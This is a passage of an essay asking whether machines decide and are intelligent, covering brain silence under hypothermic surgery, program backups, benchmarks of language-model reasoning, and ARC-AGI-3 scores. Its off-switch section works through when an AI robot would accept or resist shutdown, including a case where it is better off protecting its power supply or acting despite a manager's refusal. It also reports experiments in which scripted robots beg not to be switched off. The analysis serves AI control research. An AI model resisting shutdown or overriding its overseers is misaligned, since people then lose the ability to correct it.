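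The temperature at which a patient's brain becomes electrically silent varies a good deal. In *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001) followed 109 patients and found that only 60 percent had reached electrical silence by the time their temperature, measured behind the nose, was 18 °C or they had been cooled for 30 minutes. Silence was certain only below 12.5 °C or after more than 50 minutes of cooling.

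A companion paper, *Changes in electroencephalogram and evoked potentials during rewarming* (2001), describes how brain activity returned in the same patients. Responses to stimulation came back first, then bursts of spontaneous activity separated by silence, and then a continuous EEG. This order was not simply the reverse of the changes seen during cooling.

*Neurologic Recovery after Prolonged Circulatory Arrest in Surgery for Aortic Dissection* describes a 62-year-old woman whose surgeons stopped her circulation three times, for a total of 91 minutes. The last stop lasted 59 minutes, at an average body temperature of 22.5 °C, with her head packed in ice. Four months later, extensive tests found that her attention was moderately impaired, but her overall performance was in the normal range and she had no general cognitive decline.

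Her case is only one, so it can't establish what usually happens. It is also better evidence about stopped circulation than about how long a brain can stay electrically silent, because cooling to 22.5 °C doesn't silence most brains by itself. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* reports that 75 to 88 percent of patients still show electrical activity at 20 °C.

*Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* compares 29 patients who had aortic surgery with deep hypothermic arrest and 33 who didn't need the arrest. After surgery, 11 of the 29 (38 percent) and 13 of the 33 (39 percent) had cognitive deficits. Patients who spent longer under arrest weren't more likely to have them. The groups are too small to rule out a modest harm from the arrest, and the deficits show that heart surgery can harm the brain with or without it.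 But most patients in both groups had no such deficits.

In *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, Percy, Widman and colleagues studied people rather like the mathematician. They interviewed 29 patients, and others who knew them, about the patients' daily activities and performance at work. They reported "Full Preservation of Cognitive Abilities" in their subtitle, although interviews could miss small losses that tests would find.

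A patient's brain activity can stop when she is cooled for surgery. It makes more sense to say that her abilities survive in the structure of her brain, which the cold preserves, than to say that she loses her intelligence and a new one with the same education and memories appears as she warms up. If a mind had to be continuously active to be intelligent, the second account would be true. Somebody could accept that, but it would be strange. The counts in the pump program's storage similarly preserve its abilities while it is switched off.

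A critic could still point out that her cells stayed alive and used a little energy throughout, but the objection would then be about life rather than continuous thinking.

### Nothing to lose

The argument from restoration is harder to answer. A climber who misjudges a hold may die, but if a program makes a disastrous mistake, its owners can load a saved copy, which carries on as though nothing had happened.

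1. A choice is a real decision only if the one who chooses can lose something by getting it wrong.
2. If somebody can completely undo the loss, it was never more than a delay.
3. A program's owners can put it back exactly as it was before the mistake.
4. So the program has nothing to lose.

*Therefore* it doesn't really decide, however good its answers are.

Video games illustrate the appeal of this argument. A player who can reload a saved game may charge through a door just to see what is behind it. If her character dies, she reloads and tries again, now knowing where the enemy is. She hasn't judged a risk, because she wasn't taking one. A soldier at a real door has only one attempt, so he has to use everything he has learnt from other doors, noises and people. Much of what people admire in good judgement, such as knowing when to be careful or learning a lot from one narrow escape, may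 exist because living things can't go back and try again.

Caring may also depend on being able to die. Bekkers and Ciaunica, who think consciousness requires a living body, write that an AI "cannot die and thus cannot care". The argument from restoration doesn't rely on their view, or on the idea that an intelligent being must be precarious. It would also apply to a robot that built and repaired its own body, if somebody kept a perfect backup.

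But a backup restores only the program. If the antibiotic program recommends the wrong drug and the patient dies, reloading the program won't bring her back. Like a doctor, the program had one attempt at treating her and had to rely on what it had learnt from other cases. The game player has an easier task because she can reload the room as well as herself. A program has the same advantage only where someone can set up exactly the same situation again, as in a simulation or a chess problem.

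Restoring a program can also involve a loss. Suppose the pump program's last backup dates from before the engineer took apart her ten sound pumps. When the owners reload it, its counts go from 2 and 18 back to 2 and 8, and it returns to replacing untested pumps. If the true fault rate is 0.1, it spends 10 on a replacement when leaving the pump would have cost 6 on average. The station has lost something, but the two sides disagree about whether the program has lost anything of its own.

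The first step of the argument is also doubtful. If the engineer had a perfect backup of herself, updated every second, she might take up dangerous climbing, since she would lose only an afternoon in a fall instead of her life. This could be sensible. Having less to lose would give her reason to make different choices on cliffs, but it wouldn't make her a worse judge of cliffs or pumps.

The argument may well show that nothing matters *to* the program. That would be important to anyone who wanted the program to be a friend, or who counted caring as part of intelligence. The argument also gives testers a reason to find out how a machine acquired its skill. A machine that learnt by failing a million times in a simulation may be poor at learning from a few real cases, and testers can check this by giving it three.

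### Mortal and immortal computation

A patient under deep hypothermic arrest still differs from a program that someone has switched off.

| | What stops | How long it can safely last | Can there be two afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Most awareness of the surroundings | Hours | No |
| General anaesthesia | Responses to the surroundings, though the brain stays active | Hours, under supervision | No |
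| Deep hypothermic arrest | Circulation and, if the brain is cold enough, its electrical activity | About 20 to 30 minutes, by one estimate | No |
| Switching off a stored program | All of its processing | As long as the storage lasts | Yes, on as many machines as the owners like |

The estimate for hypothermic arrest comes from *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* and applies to body temperatures between 14.1 and 20 °C. The patient's time in arrest is limited because her brain is slowly harmed even in the cold, whereas a program can stay on a disk for years before it is run again.

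Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, calls this the difference between *mortal* and *immortal* computation. An ordinary digital program is immortal in his sense because what it has learnt is separate from the machine that runs it. If the machine breaks, another can carry on from a stored copy. In mortal computation, what a system has learnt works only in the hardware that learnt it, and is lost when that hardware fails.

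Brains are mortal in this sense. Even if a surgeon could measure the strength of every connection in the mathematician's brain, the figures would be of little use in anyone else's, because other people's neurons are connected differently. The mathematician can pass on what she knows only by teaching, which is slow and leaves a lot out.

Machines could be mortal too, in the sense that what they learn could be lost with their hardware. Suppose two pump controllers have cheap analogue gauges. One gauge reads 10 percent too high, and its controller has learnt by trial and error to allow for this. If someone copies that controller's settings to the other, whose gauge is accurate, the second controller will be about 10 percent out. Hinton has suggested that it might be worth building computers whose learning depends on the peculiarities of their hardware, because they could use much less power.

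Such a controller wouldn't be alive, and its owner could still switch it off, so whether a program can be copied depends on how engineers have built the machine. They could even make an ordinary program irreplaceable by destroying all its backups. If intelligence required being irreplaceable, destroying the last backup would make the program a candidate for intelligence without changing its next decision about a pump.

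### When it pays to accept a switch

People who expect an intelligent being to keep itself going may doubt that a machine is intelligent if it lets others turn it off. This doubt is somewhat reasonable, because staying on is useful for nearly any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell says of a robot sent to get coffee, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that knows exactly what it should do therefore seems foolish if it lets anyone turn it off.

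The case is different if the robot isn't sure what it should do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, giving the person no chance to stop it, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

For example, a robot that runs the pumping station considers draining a reservoir tonight to clean it. It estimates a 0.6 probability that this would benefit the manager by 10, and a 0.4 probability that it would spoil a plan the robot doesn't know about, for a loss of 8.

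| Robot's choice | If draining helps (0.6) | If draining harms (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain at once | +10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it to a manager who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Proposing to drain the reservoir is worth 3.2 more than draining it at once, because the manager prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 by pressing the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always stops harmful actions and allows the others, proposing an action is never worse than the best alternative. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might either help or harm.

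This depends on whoever controls the switch knowing something about whether the robot's proposals are good. If a random power cut stopped half of the proposals, waiting would be worth only half of 2.8, or 1.4, and the robot would do better to protect its power supply.

A real manager falls somewhere between a faultless judge and a power cut. Suppose she judges correctly with probability *q*, whether draining would help or harm. The value of waiting is then

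0.6 × *q* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *q*) × 8 = 9.2*q* − 3.2.

Waiting is worth 5.08 if she is right 90 percent of the time but only 2.32 if she is right 60 percent of the time, in which case the robot should drain the reservoir without asking. The two options are worth the same when *q* is 6/9.2, or about 65 percent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to offer a big red off-switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car, because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler has little idea when to stop a car.

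Making robots extremely unsure of themselves makes them less useful, though it might seem safest. A robot that has no idea what anyone wants can't pick a sensible action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence warranted had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value for their users. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

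The result for imperfect judges uses particular assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes these assumptions and works out what the robot will do for any pattern of belief and human error. The robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### Neth's objection

The philosopher Sven Neth doubts that uncertainty gives people much security. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), he gives the example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects what she really wants, asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she will refuse in the one case in ten where she would dislike the hotel, and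 the booking is worth 45 on average in the other nine.

The gain of 0.5 is so small that a few misleading answers wipe it out. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 45 − 0.1 × *e* × 5 = 40.5 − 41*e*.

This falls below 40 once *e* is more than about 1.2 percent. Rob might mishear Alice, and she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. Neth thinks such misleading signals are widespread. He grants that some readers may find an error rate above 1 percent too pessimistic, but says he can construct a similar case for any rate above zero by making Rob more confident.

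The figure of 1.2 percent is correct only if Alice errs as often about important matters as about trivial ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people mostly err when little is at stake. In their model, the probability that the person allows an action worth *U* to her is 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and β is larger for people who make more mistakes. If β is 2, Alice would turn down a hotel worth 2 to her about 27 percent of the time, but one worth 20 only about once in 22,000 times. In Neth's example she would then be wrong nearly 3 percent of the time overall, yet asking her would still be worth about 40.4. The value of asking her therefore depends on which mistakes she makes as well as how many. Neth's objection still applies when the errors come from a bad telephone line, which garbles important answers as easily as trivial ones.

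Neth also points out that listening to someone is different from deferring to her. In the earlier example, the manager is right 60 percent of the time. If she says no, the probability that draining the reservoir would help falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Draining it is still worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, which is better than doing nothing. A robot that could hear her answer and then decide for itself would therefore drain the reservoir, even after taking her refusal into account.

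Neth's other main point is that an AI agent may not value information. An agent that gives special weight to the worst outcome may avoid evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also generally too demanding for computers, so real agents will at best approximate it. Neth argues that if an agent gives any probability to updating in the wrong way, it should turn down free information in some situations.

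This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee that powerful machines will always let people stop them. Whether Rob defers depends on Rob's initial beliefs, and getting those right may be as hard as telling Rob exactly what Alice wants. Neth's examples give much less support to the view that accepting a switch is a sign of stupidity. In the reservoir case with a reliable manager, a robot that prevented her from stopping it would be making the worse choice by its own standards, while in the case with the toddler, refusing would be the better choice. Resisting shutdown therefore doesn't prove that a machine is intelligent, and accepting a switch can be a sound decision.

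### What makes people hesitate

Some evidence suggests that people treat a machine's intelligence as a reason not to switch it off. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play Mastermind, a game of finding a hidden combination of colours, together with a cat-like robot called iCat. The robot made either good or poor suggestions and was either agreeable or disagreeable. For instance, the agreeable robot politely asked whether it could make a suggestion, while the disagreeable one insisted that it was its turn.

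According to the players' instructions, switching off the robot would erase its memory and personality forever. After eight minutes of play, an experimenter told each player over a walkie-talkie to switch it off with a dial. The robot immediately begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the player turned the dial.

All 38 people whose results counted switched it off. On average, they took the following times to finish doing so.

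| | Agreeable robot | Disagreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 34.5 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
| Poor suggestions | 17.7 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

The difference between good and poor suggestions only just reached statistical significance. Each group with the clever robot had only 8 people and each group with the other robot had 11, so Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results. They interpret the delay as a sign that people saw the robot as more alive, but it could also have come from politeness or from curiosity about what an entertaining robot would say next.

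In a later study, *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) let people choose whether to switch off Nao, a small humanlike robot. They analysed 85 people who had planned a week's activities and played a question-and-answer game with it. The robot joked and talked about itself with some people and kept strictly to the task with others. Afterwards, a voice over the loudspeakers told them that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot then said that it was scared and asked them not to switch it off.

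Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear it. Some said they felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do, or afraid of doing something wrong.

Among the people who tried to switch the robot off, those who had met the task-focused version waited an average of 14.4 seconds after its plea, compared with 6.2 seconds for those who had met the chatty one. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that an emotional plea from a businesslike machine may have confused people. Without the plea, the averages were 4.3 and 5.1 seconds respectively.

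Both experiments measure what people take a robot to be. The researchers wrote Nao's plea in advance, and an experimenter in another room controlled the conversation. When Nao made the plea, 30 percent of people left it on, compared with 2 percent when it didn't. The plea didn't improve any of the robot's decisions, and manufacturers could give the same line to a machine as simple as a toaster.

### Whether it would be wrong to press the switch

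Reluctance to switch off a robot may be more a moral feeling than a judgement about how intelligent it is. Bekkers and Ciaunica present the moral question as a choice between two machines that need the same power socket. One runs an AI that says it is conscious and afraid of death. The other is an incubator keeping alive a premature baby, who can't speak. Resources are running out, so someone has to unplug one machine to save the other.

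They would unplug the AI because they think it can't have experiences. At the most basic level, they take experience to be the process of living through something, which continues even when a person feels nothing. Someone who loses a toe under anaesthetic, for example, lives through the loss without feeling the cut. In their view, only a living thing that produces and maintains itself can undergo anything in this sense, so unplugging the AI harms nobody, even if it pleads movingly.

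They separate consciousness from intelligence and allow that a machine without life could be a superintelligent and powerful agent. They regard such a machine as a danger to people.

Their example also supports this separation. The AI in the story may well reason better than the baby about everything. Most people would still save the baby, even if an engineer made the AI twice as clever. People evidently consider more than intelligence when they judge whom it would be wrong to unplug, and here intelligence may not count at all.

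The choice is less useful as a test of whether an AI matters morally. A person who thought there was a one in ten chance that the AI was conscious could also save the baby, since the baby almost certainly has more to lose. The case is harder when nobody else needs the socket. Bekkers and Ciaunica still say that unplugging is permissible, because they put the probability that the AI is conscious at roughly zero. That estimate depends on their theory that consciousness is fundamental and that living bodies are how individual minds appear. They accept that scientific evidence alone can't establish such a theory, and defend it as simpler and more coherent than its rivals. A reader who finds the theory less convincing than they do has reason to be less certain that the AI isn't conscious.

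For that reader, it matters what pressing the switch does. If the AI is conscious, saving its state and restarting it next week is more like anaesthetising it than killing it, while deleting every copy may be more like killing it. The same switch could do either, and the AI would have been equally skilled at choosing antibiotics up to that moment.

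## How far present systems decide well and learn from results

Premise 6 is that some machine now running can decide soundly under uncertainty and learn from results over a wide range of problems. Only evidence about actual machines can support it. Language models are the obvious candidates, because the same model can write software, summarise a contract and recommend an antibiotic, whereas MYCIN could do only the last of these. It is harder to tell from ordinary use whether a model chooses well, because people seldom find out what the best choice would have been. Researchers therefore set problems for which they can calculate the best choice.

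### Four buttons

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, gave people and models the same game. It has four buttons, and each shows red or green when the player presses it. Three show the two colours equally often, and the fourth shows red 90 percent of the time. In each round, the game covers up to three buttons and the player presses one of the others. After 2 to 15 rounds, the player has to name the biased button.

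At the start, each button has a probability of 0.25 of being the biased one. If button A shows red, Bayesian updating raises its probability to

0.9 × 0.25 / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.375.

A second red raises it to 0.52, while a green on the first press would have cut it to 0.06. Like the engineer with her pumps, the player must decide what to test and work out what the results mean. In this game the best testing strategy is simply to press whichever uncovered button is currently most likely to be the biased one.

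A perfect player would name the right button in 67.8 percent of games, and someone guessing at random would do so in 25 percent. The 46 people who completed the experiment played 100 games each and averaged about 61 percent. The best models, such as GPT-5 mini, did about as well as these people.

Guiomar and colleagues also measured separately how well players chose which buttons to press and how well they interpreted the colours they saw. They calculated how often the best possible answer, given the colours each player had seen, would have been right. Suppose this figure was 64 percent for a player who scored 61 percent, and the best button presses would have raised it to 67.8 percent. That player lost 3.8 points by pressing the wrong buttons and 3 by misreading the colours.

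Several models that reasoned at length before answering read the evidence as well as people did, or better. But every model chose its buttons less well than people did, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one. Across eight models, longer reasoning reduced the loss from misreading the evidence by 10.9 points on average, but the loss from poor choice of buttons by only 3.0. One model, gpt-oss-20b, still chose less well than people even though it used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on choosing buttons, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 on its final answer.

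These models were therefore better at drawing conclusions than at gathering information. That would be a weakness in the antibiotic program if it had to choose which tests to order. The strongest models now in use are newer and may have less of this weakness.

The same model can also do well or badly depending on how people run it. Without long reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. After 15 rounds, the button it named had a 52 percent chance of being the biased one, given the evidence it had gathered, compared with 80 percent when it used long reasoning.

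### Revising probabilities

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a pump being faulty and 0.5 to it being sound. If it bought a bet on each at those prices, with the winning bet paying 1, it would spend 1.1 and get back 1 whatever the state of the pump. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses Dutch books to test whether a model's probabilities are consistent, both within one conversation and across separate ones.

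The researchers also had models play Twenty Questions about animals and classify invented proteins using invented experiments. The models can't have read about these proteins, and the researchers can work out what the evidence supports after each result. Without reasoning, models generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler cases and stayed consistent over more than ten results. Where no exact formula existed, models that could write and run code came close to the right answer. Running code is fair as long as the model decides what to calculate, since the engineer may use a calculator too.

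Other experiments had less favorable results. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which evidence arrives makes no difference. For example, suppose the odds that the engineer's pump is faulty start at 1 to 4. If an alarm multiplies them by 9 and a strange noise doubles them, they end at 18 to 4 whichever came first. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes models deciding whether to convict a defendant. Large models came fairly close to Bayesian updating, but when weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction fell sharply. Prompting the models to follow Bayes' rule didn't remove such errors.

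*BayesBench* (2026) tested seven models whose weights anyone can download and found that larger models sometimes became too confident in a coin-tossing task. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models updated their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way at first but got worse at it as games went on. A hospital that tested a program only on short cases could easily miss such a decline.

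*TextBandit* (2025) had four small models choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, without letting them reason first. Qwen3-4B picked the best option 89.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for the larger Qwen3-8B and 25.4 percent for Phi-2. Models often settled on an option that had done well early and stopped trying the others. The results show that a larger model isn't always a better decision-maker, but they are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

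Probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Suppose a program gives 90 percent confidence to each of a hundred diagnoses and gets 60 of them right. It may be impossible to make a Dutch book against the program, but it is badly *calibrated*, meaning its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. The Dutch-book tests by Filbry and colleagues deliberately leave calibration out, so that a failure points to the model's logic and not to gaps in its knowledge. A hospital would care more about calibration, because its doctors have to know when to overrule the program. A commenter on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, argues that a professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, while a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. The commenter gives no measurements, but a hospital could check the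 claim by comparing the program's stated confidence with its record.

### What counts as learning

The instructions for the button game explain how the buttons work. A system that learns from tests may also have to discover the rules, and it matters where the discovery is stored.

| | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights | Until somebody retrains or replaces the model |
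| Learning within a task | The text and stored calculations the model is working from | Until the task ends |
| Keeping what was learnt | Saved notes, or weights that somebody retrains on the results | As long as the owners keep them |

The pump program's counts both guide its next decision and remain in storage afterwards. In a language model, using a result and storing it are usually separate, so the engineer's chatbot could lose her test result once the conversation ended.

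David Duffy, another reader at Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that damages memory. He doesn't think such a deficit means a person lacks general intelligence. This is a good reply to the objection that a system which forgets so much isn't intelligent, if the claim is only that the system decides well within a task. But an employer would have good reason to prefer a system that remembers what it learnt earlier in the week.

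### Games without instructions

François Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes tests of that ability. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its latest tests, a set of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and acts by pressing one of a few keys or clicking a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

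The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a good human player finishes a level in 10 actions, an AI system that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25 percent, and one that takes 100 would score 1 percent. Later levels count for more. The foundation normally stops a model after five times the human number of actions, when it could score at most 4 percent on the level. Only actions that affect the game count, so reasoning does not lower the score.

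Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation used a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the easier public games.

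AI systems made rapid progress on the private games between March and September 2026.

| Model | Score on the standard test |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at the March release | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% |

The first figure comes from the foundation's April revision of its paper, and the last from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra wrote itself notes in a shorthand it made up for the games, such as a line giving the turn, the player's position and the direction the player was facing. When researchers let it run code in a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

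It is unclear how much of this is learning within the task, because a developer can train a model on many similar games beforehand. The benchmark's makers think something like this happened with its two predecessors. In one of those tests, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the numbers in a grid by the colours ARC uses for them, although nobody had told it about the colours.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on similar games, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used. Astra also came out after the format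 was public, so the same doubt applies to it. Because the games are private, a model is very unlikely to be just remembering the solutions, but the test doesn't show how different the games are from anything it has practised.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world. The same action in the same situation also always has the same result, so the player's uncertainty is about the rules. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore a better test of learning than of weighing unreliable evidence, which the button game tests more directly.

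### Why one model got two scores

Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same private games. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves.

On the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. OpenAI had found in July that these two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The official harness had discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history became too long.

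The pump program shows why forgetting can be so harmful. Suppose somebody resets its counts to 2 and 8 after each decision. A sound pump raises the second count to 9, which gives an estimated fault rate of 2/11, but the reset then erases that change. The estimate never falls below one in six, so the program keeps replacing pumps. Its learning rule is as good as before, but it can't keep results from one decision to the next.

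| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. That is a good reason not to compare one model's score on the adapter with another's on the standard harness. But the headline goes too far, because the adapter can't supply the ability by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same two features and scored only 38.3 percent, on easier games.

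Some harnesses contain part of the solution. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent without a special harness and 97.1 percent with one that researchers had built around a few public games. In another game, it scored 0.0 percent with or without it. People had put strategies into that harness, and these helped only where they fit. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet sensibly rules out harnesses made for the benchmark and accepts general settings available to every customer.

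Perception is unlikely to explain the gap between Astra's two scores, because the adapter changes Astra's memory but not its perception. The subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes performance on ARC-AGI-3 to perception rather than planning, which may be right for some systems.

The weights are the same in both tests, so the ability to learn these games belongs to the model together with its working memory. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should succeed on the standard harness, which also makes it easier to compare companies. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because nobody erased the human players' thoughts between moves. But ARC Prize can't read the reasoning the adapter preserves, so it's harder to check how Astra reaches its answers.

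With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect. But Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 private games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted.

Neither harness tests what Astra retains after a game ends. The notes last for one game, and the benchmark scores a player's first encounter with each game. A person who had played fifty of these games would probably start the next with a better idea of what to try.

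### The case for saying that general intelligence is here

In February 2026, before any of these scores, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

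1. General intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each.
2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike way of thinking, or more ability than people have. No individual person meets all of these conditions.
3. We don't look inside other people's heads to find out whether they are intelligent. We infer it from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving.
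4. We should use the same standard for machines.
5. By this standard, the best language models have shown enough breadth and depth.

*Therefore* they have general intelligence.

Step 3 is an *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. No single test settles the matter. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any people make either. Chen and colleagues think the best models had reached the first two levels.

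The headline on their article includes the claim that "the evidence is clear", which was too strong at the time. A month later, the best model scored 0.50 percent on games that some untrained people could finish. The harness accounted for part of the low score, but most people would have doubts about an expert who couldn't work out a simple game. Astra's results have removed much of this objection. Other objections remain, including the poor choice of tests in the button game. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one contributor says models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because they learn from courts' written decisions, which leave out reasons that often settle a case.

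*Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply on another blog, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so a machine may have it in one sense and not in another. The experiments fit this description well, since a model can match people at reading evidence but choose worse evidence to read.

Chen and colleagues argue that lacking a body doesn't rule out intelligence in a model. They say people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner replies at Daily Nous that Hawking did have a body, and that bodies may matter because general intelligence requires adapting to feedback from one's surroundings. This is a better reason to care about bodies, but models without bodies adapt to feedback in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

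Daniel Story raises a more awkward problem in the same discussion. If general intelligence means being able to do almost every cognitive task that people can do, and controlling a body is partly cognitive, then a mind without a body lacks something the definition requires. Chen and colleagues can keep their conclusion by leaving bodily tasks out of the definition, but they need to say why.

On autonomy, they accept that models don't form independent goals and usually act only when a user gives them a task. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but only when asked. Such an oracle would be intelligent, so intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Conner thinks they needed to argue for this, because some people hold that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations. The oracle is a good example of deciding well without autonomy,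 which is enough for premise 3, but it is less convincing to people who count choosing goals as part of general intelligence.

### Whether people and models are comparable

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, objects to step 4. Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes and judge both by their outputs. Vannacci argues that only the human mind is a black box, because we don't fully understand how it works. People built language models and know that they work by statistically optimising the prediction of the next token. On this view, that mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without adding intelligence. Showing that a machine is intelligent would, for Vannacci, require evidence that its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour.

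The explanation that a model "predicts tokens" applies equally well to every language model, so it can't explain why some do better than others. Opus 4.6 and Astra both produce tokens one after another, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 percent on the standard harness and Astra scored 62.7 percent. To explain the difference, we would have to describe what each model does with the information from the game. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that people have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

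Vannacci's condition is also too demanding. If human intelligence comes from how the brain works, a complete science of the brain would explain everything intelligent people do. By the same reasoning, we would then have no need to call them intelligent, though their abilities would not have changed.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a stronger objection at Daily Nous. He agrees that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says we should also use everything else we know. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance in an ordinary grocery, but she should be more careful if she knows that many people have spent a long time making things that only look like fruit. Similarly, we know that other people have human brains, and that engineers trained language models on human writing.

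Some made-up figures show how this affects the argument. Suppose a sceptic gives a model a 0.1 probability of being intelligent. An intelligent system would converse well with probability 0.9. An unintelligent one trained on human writing might also do so with probability 0.2. After a good conversation, the sceptic's probability should be

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.33.

Suppose instead that the model solves a set of secret games, which an unintelligent system would have only a 0.01 probability of solving. Replacing 0.2 with 0.01 gives a 0.91 probability that the model is intelligent. So Maudlin is right that the same conversation is weaker evidence about a model than about a person, but the remedy is to use tests that a system is unlikely to pass by imitation. The value of ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on how well it prevents systems from passing with practised answers.

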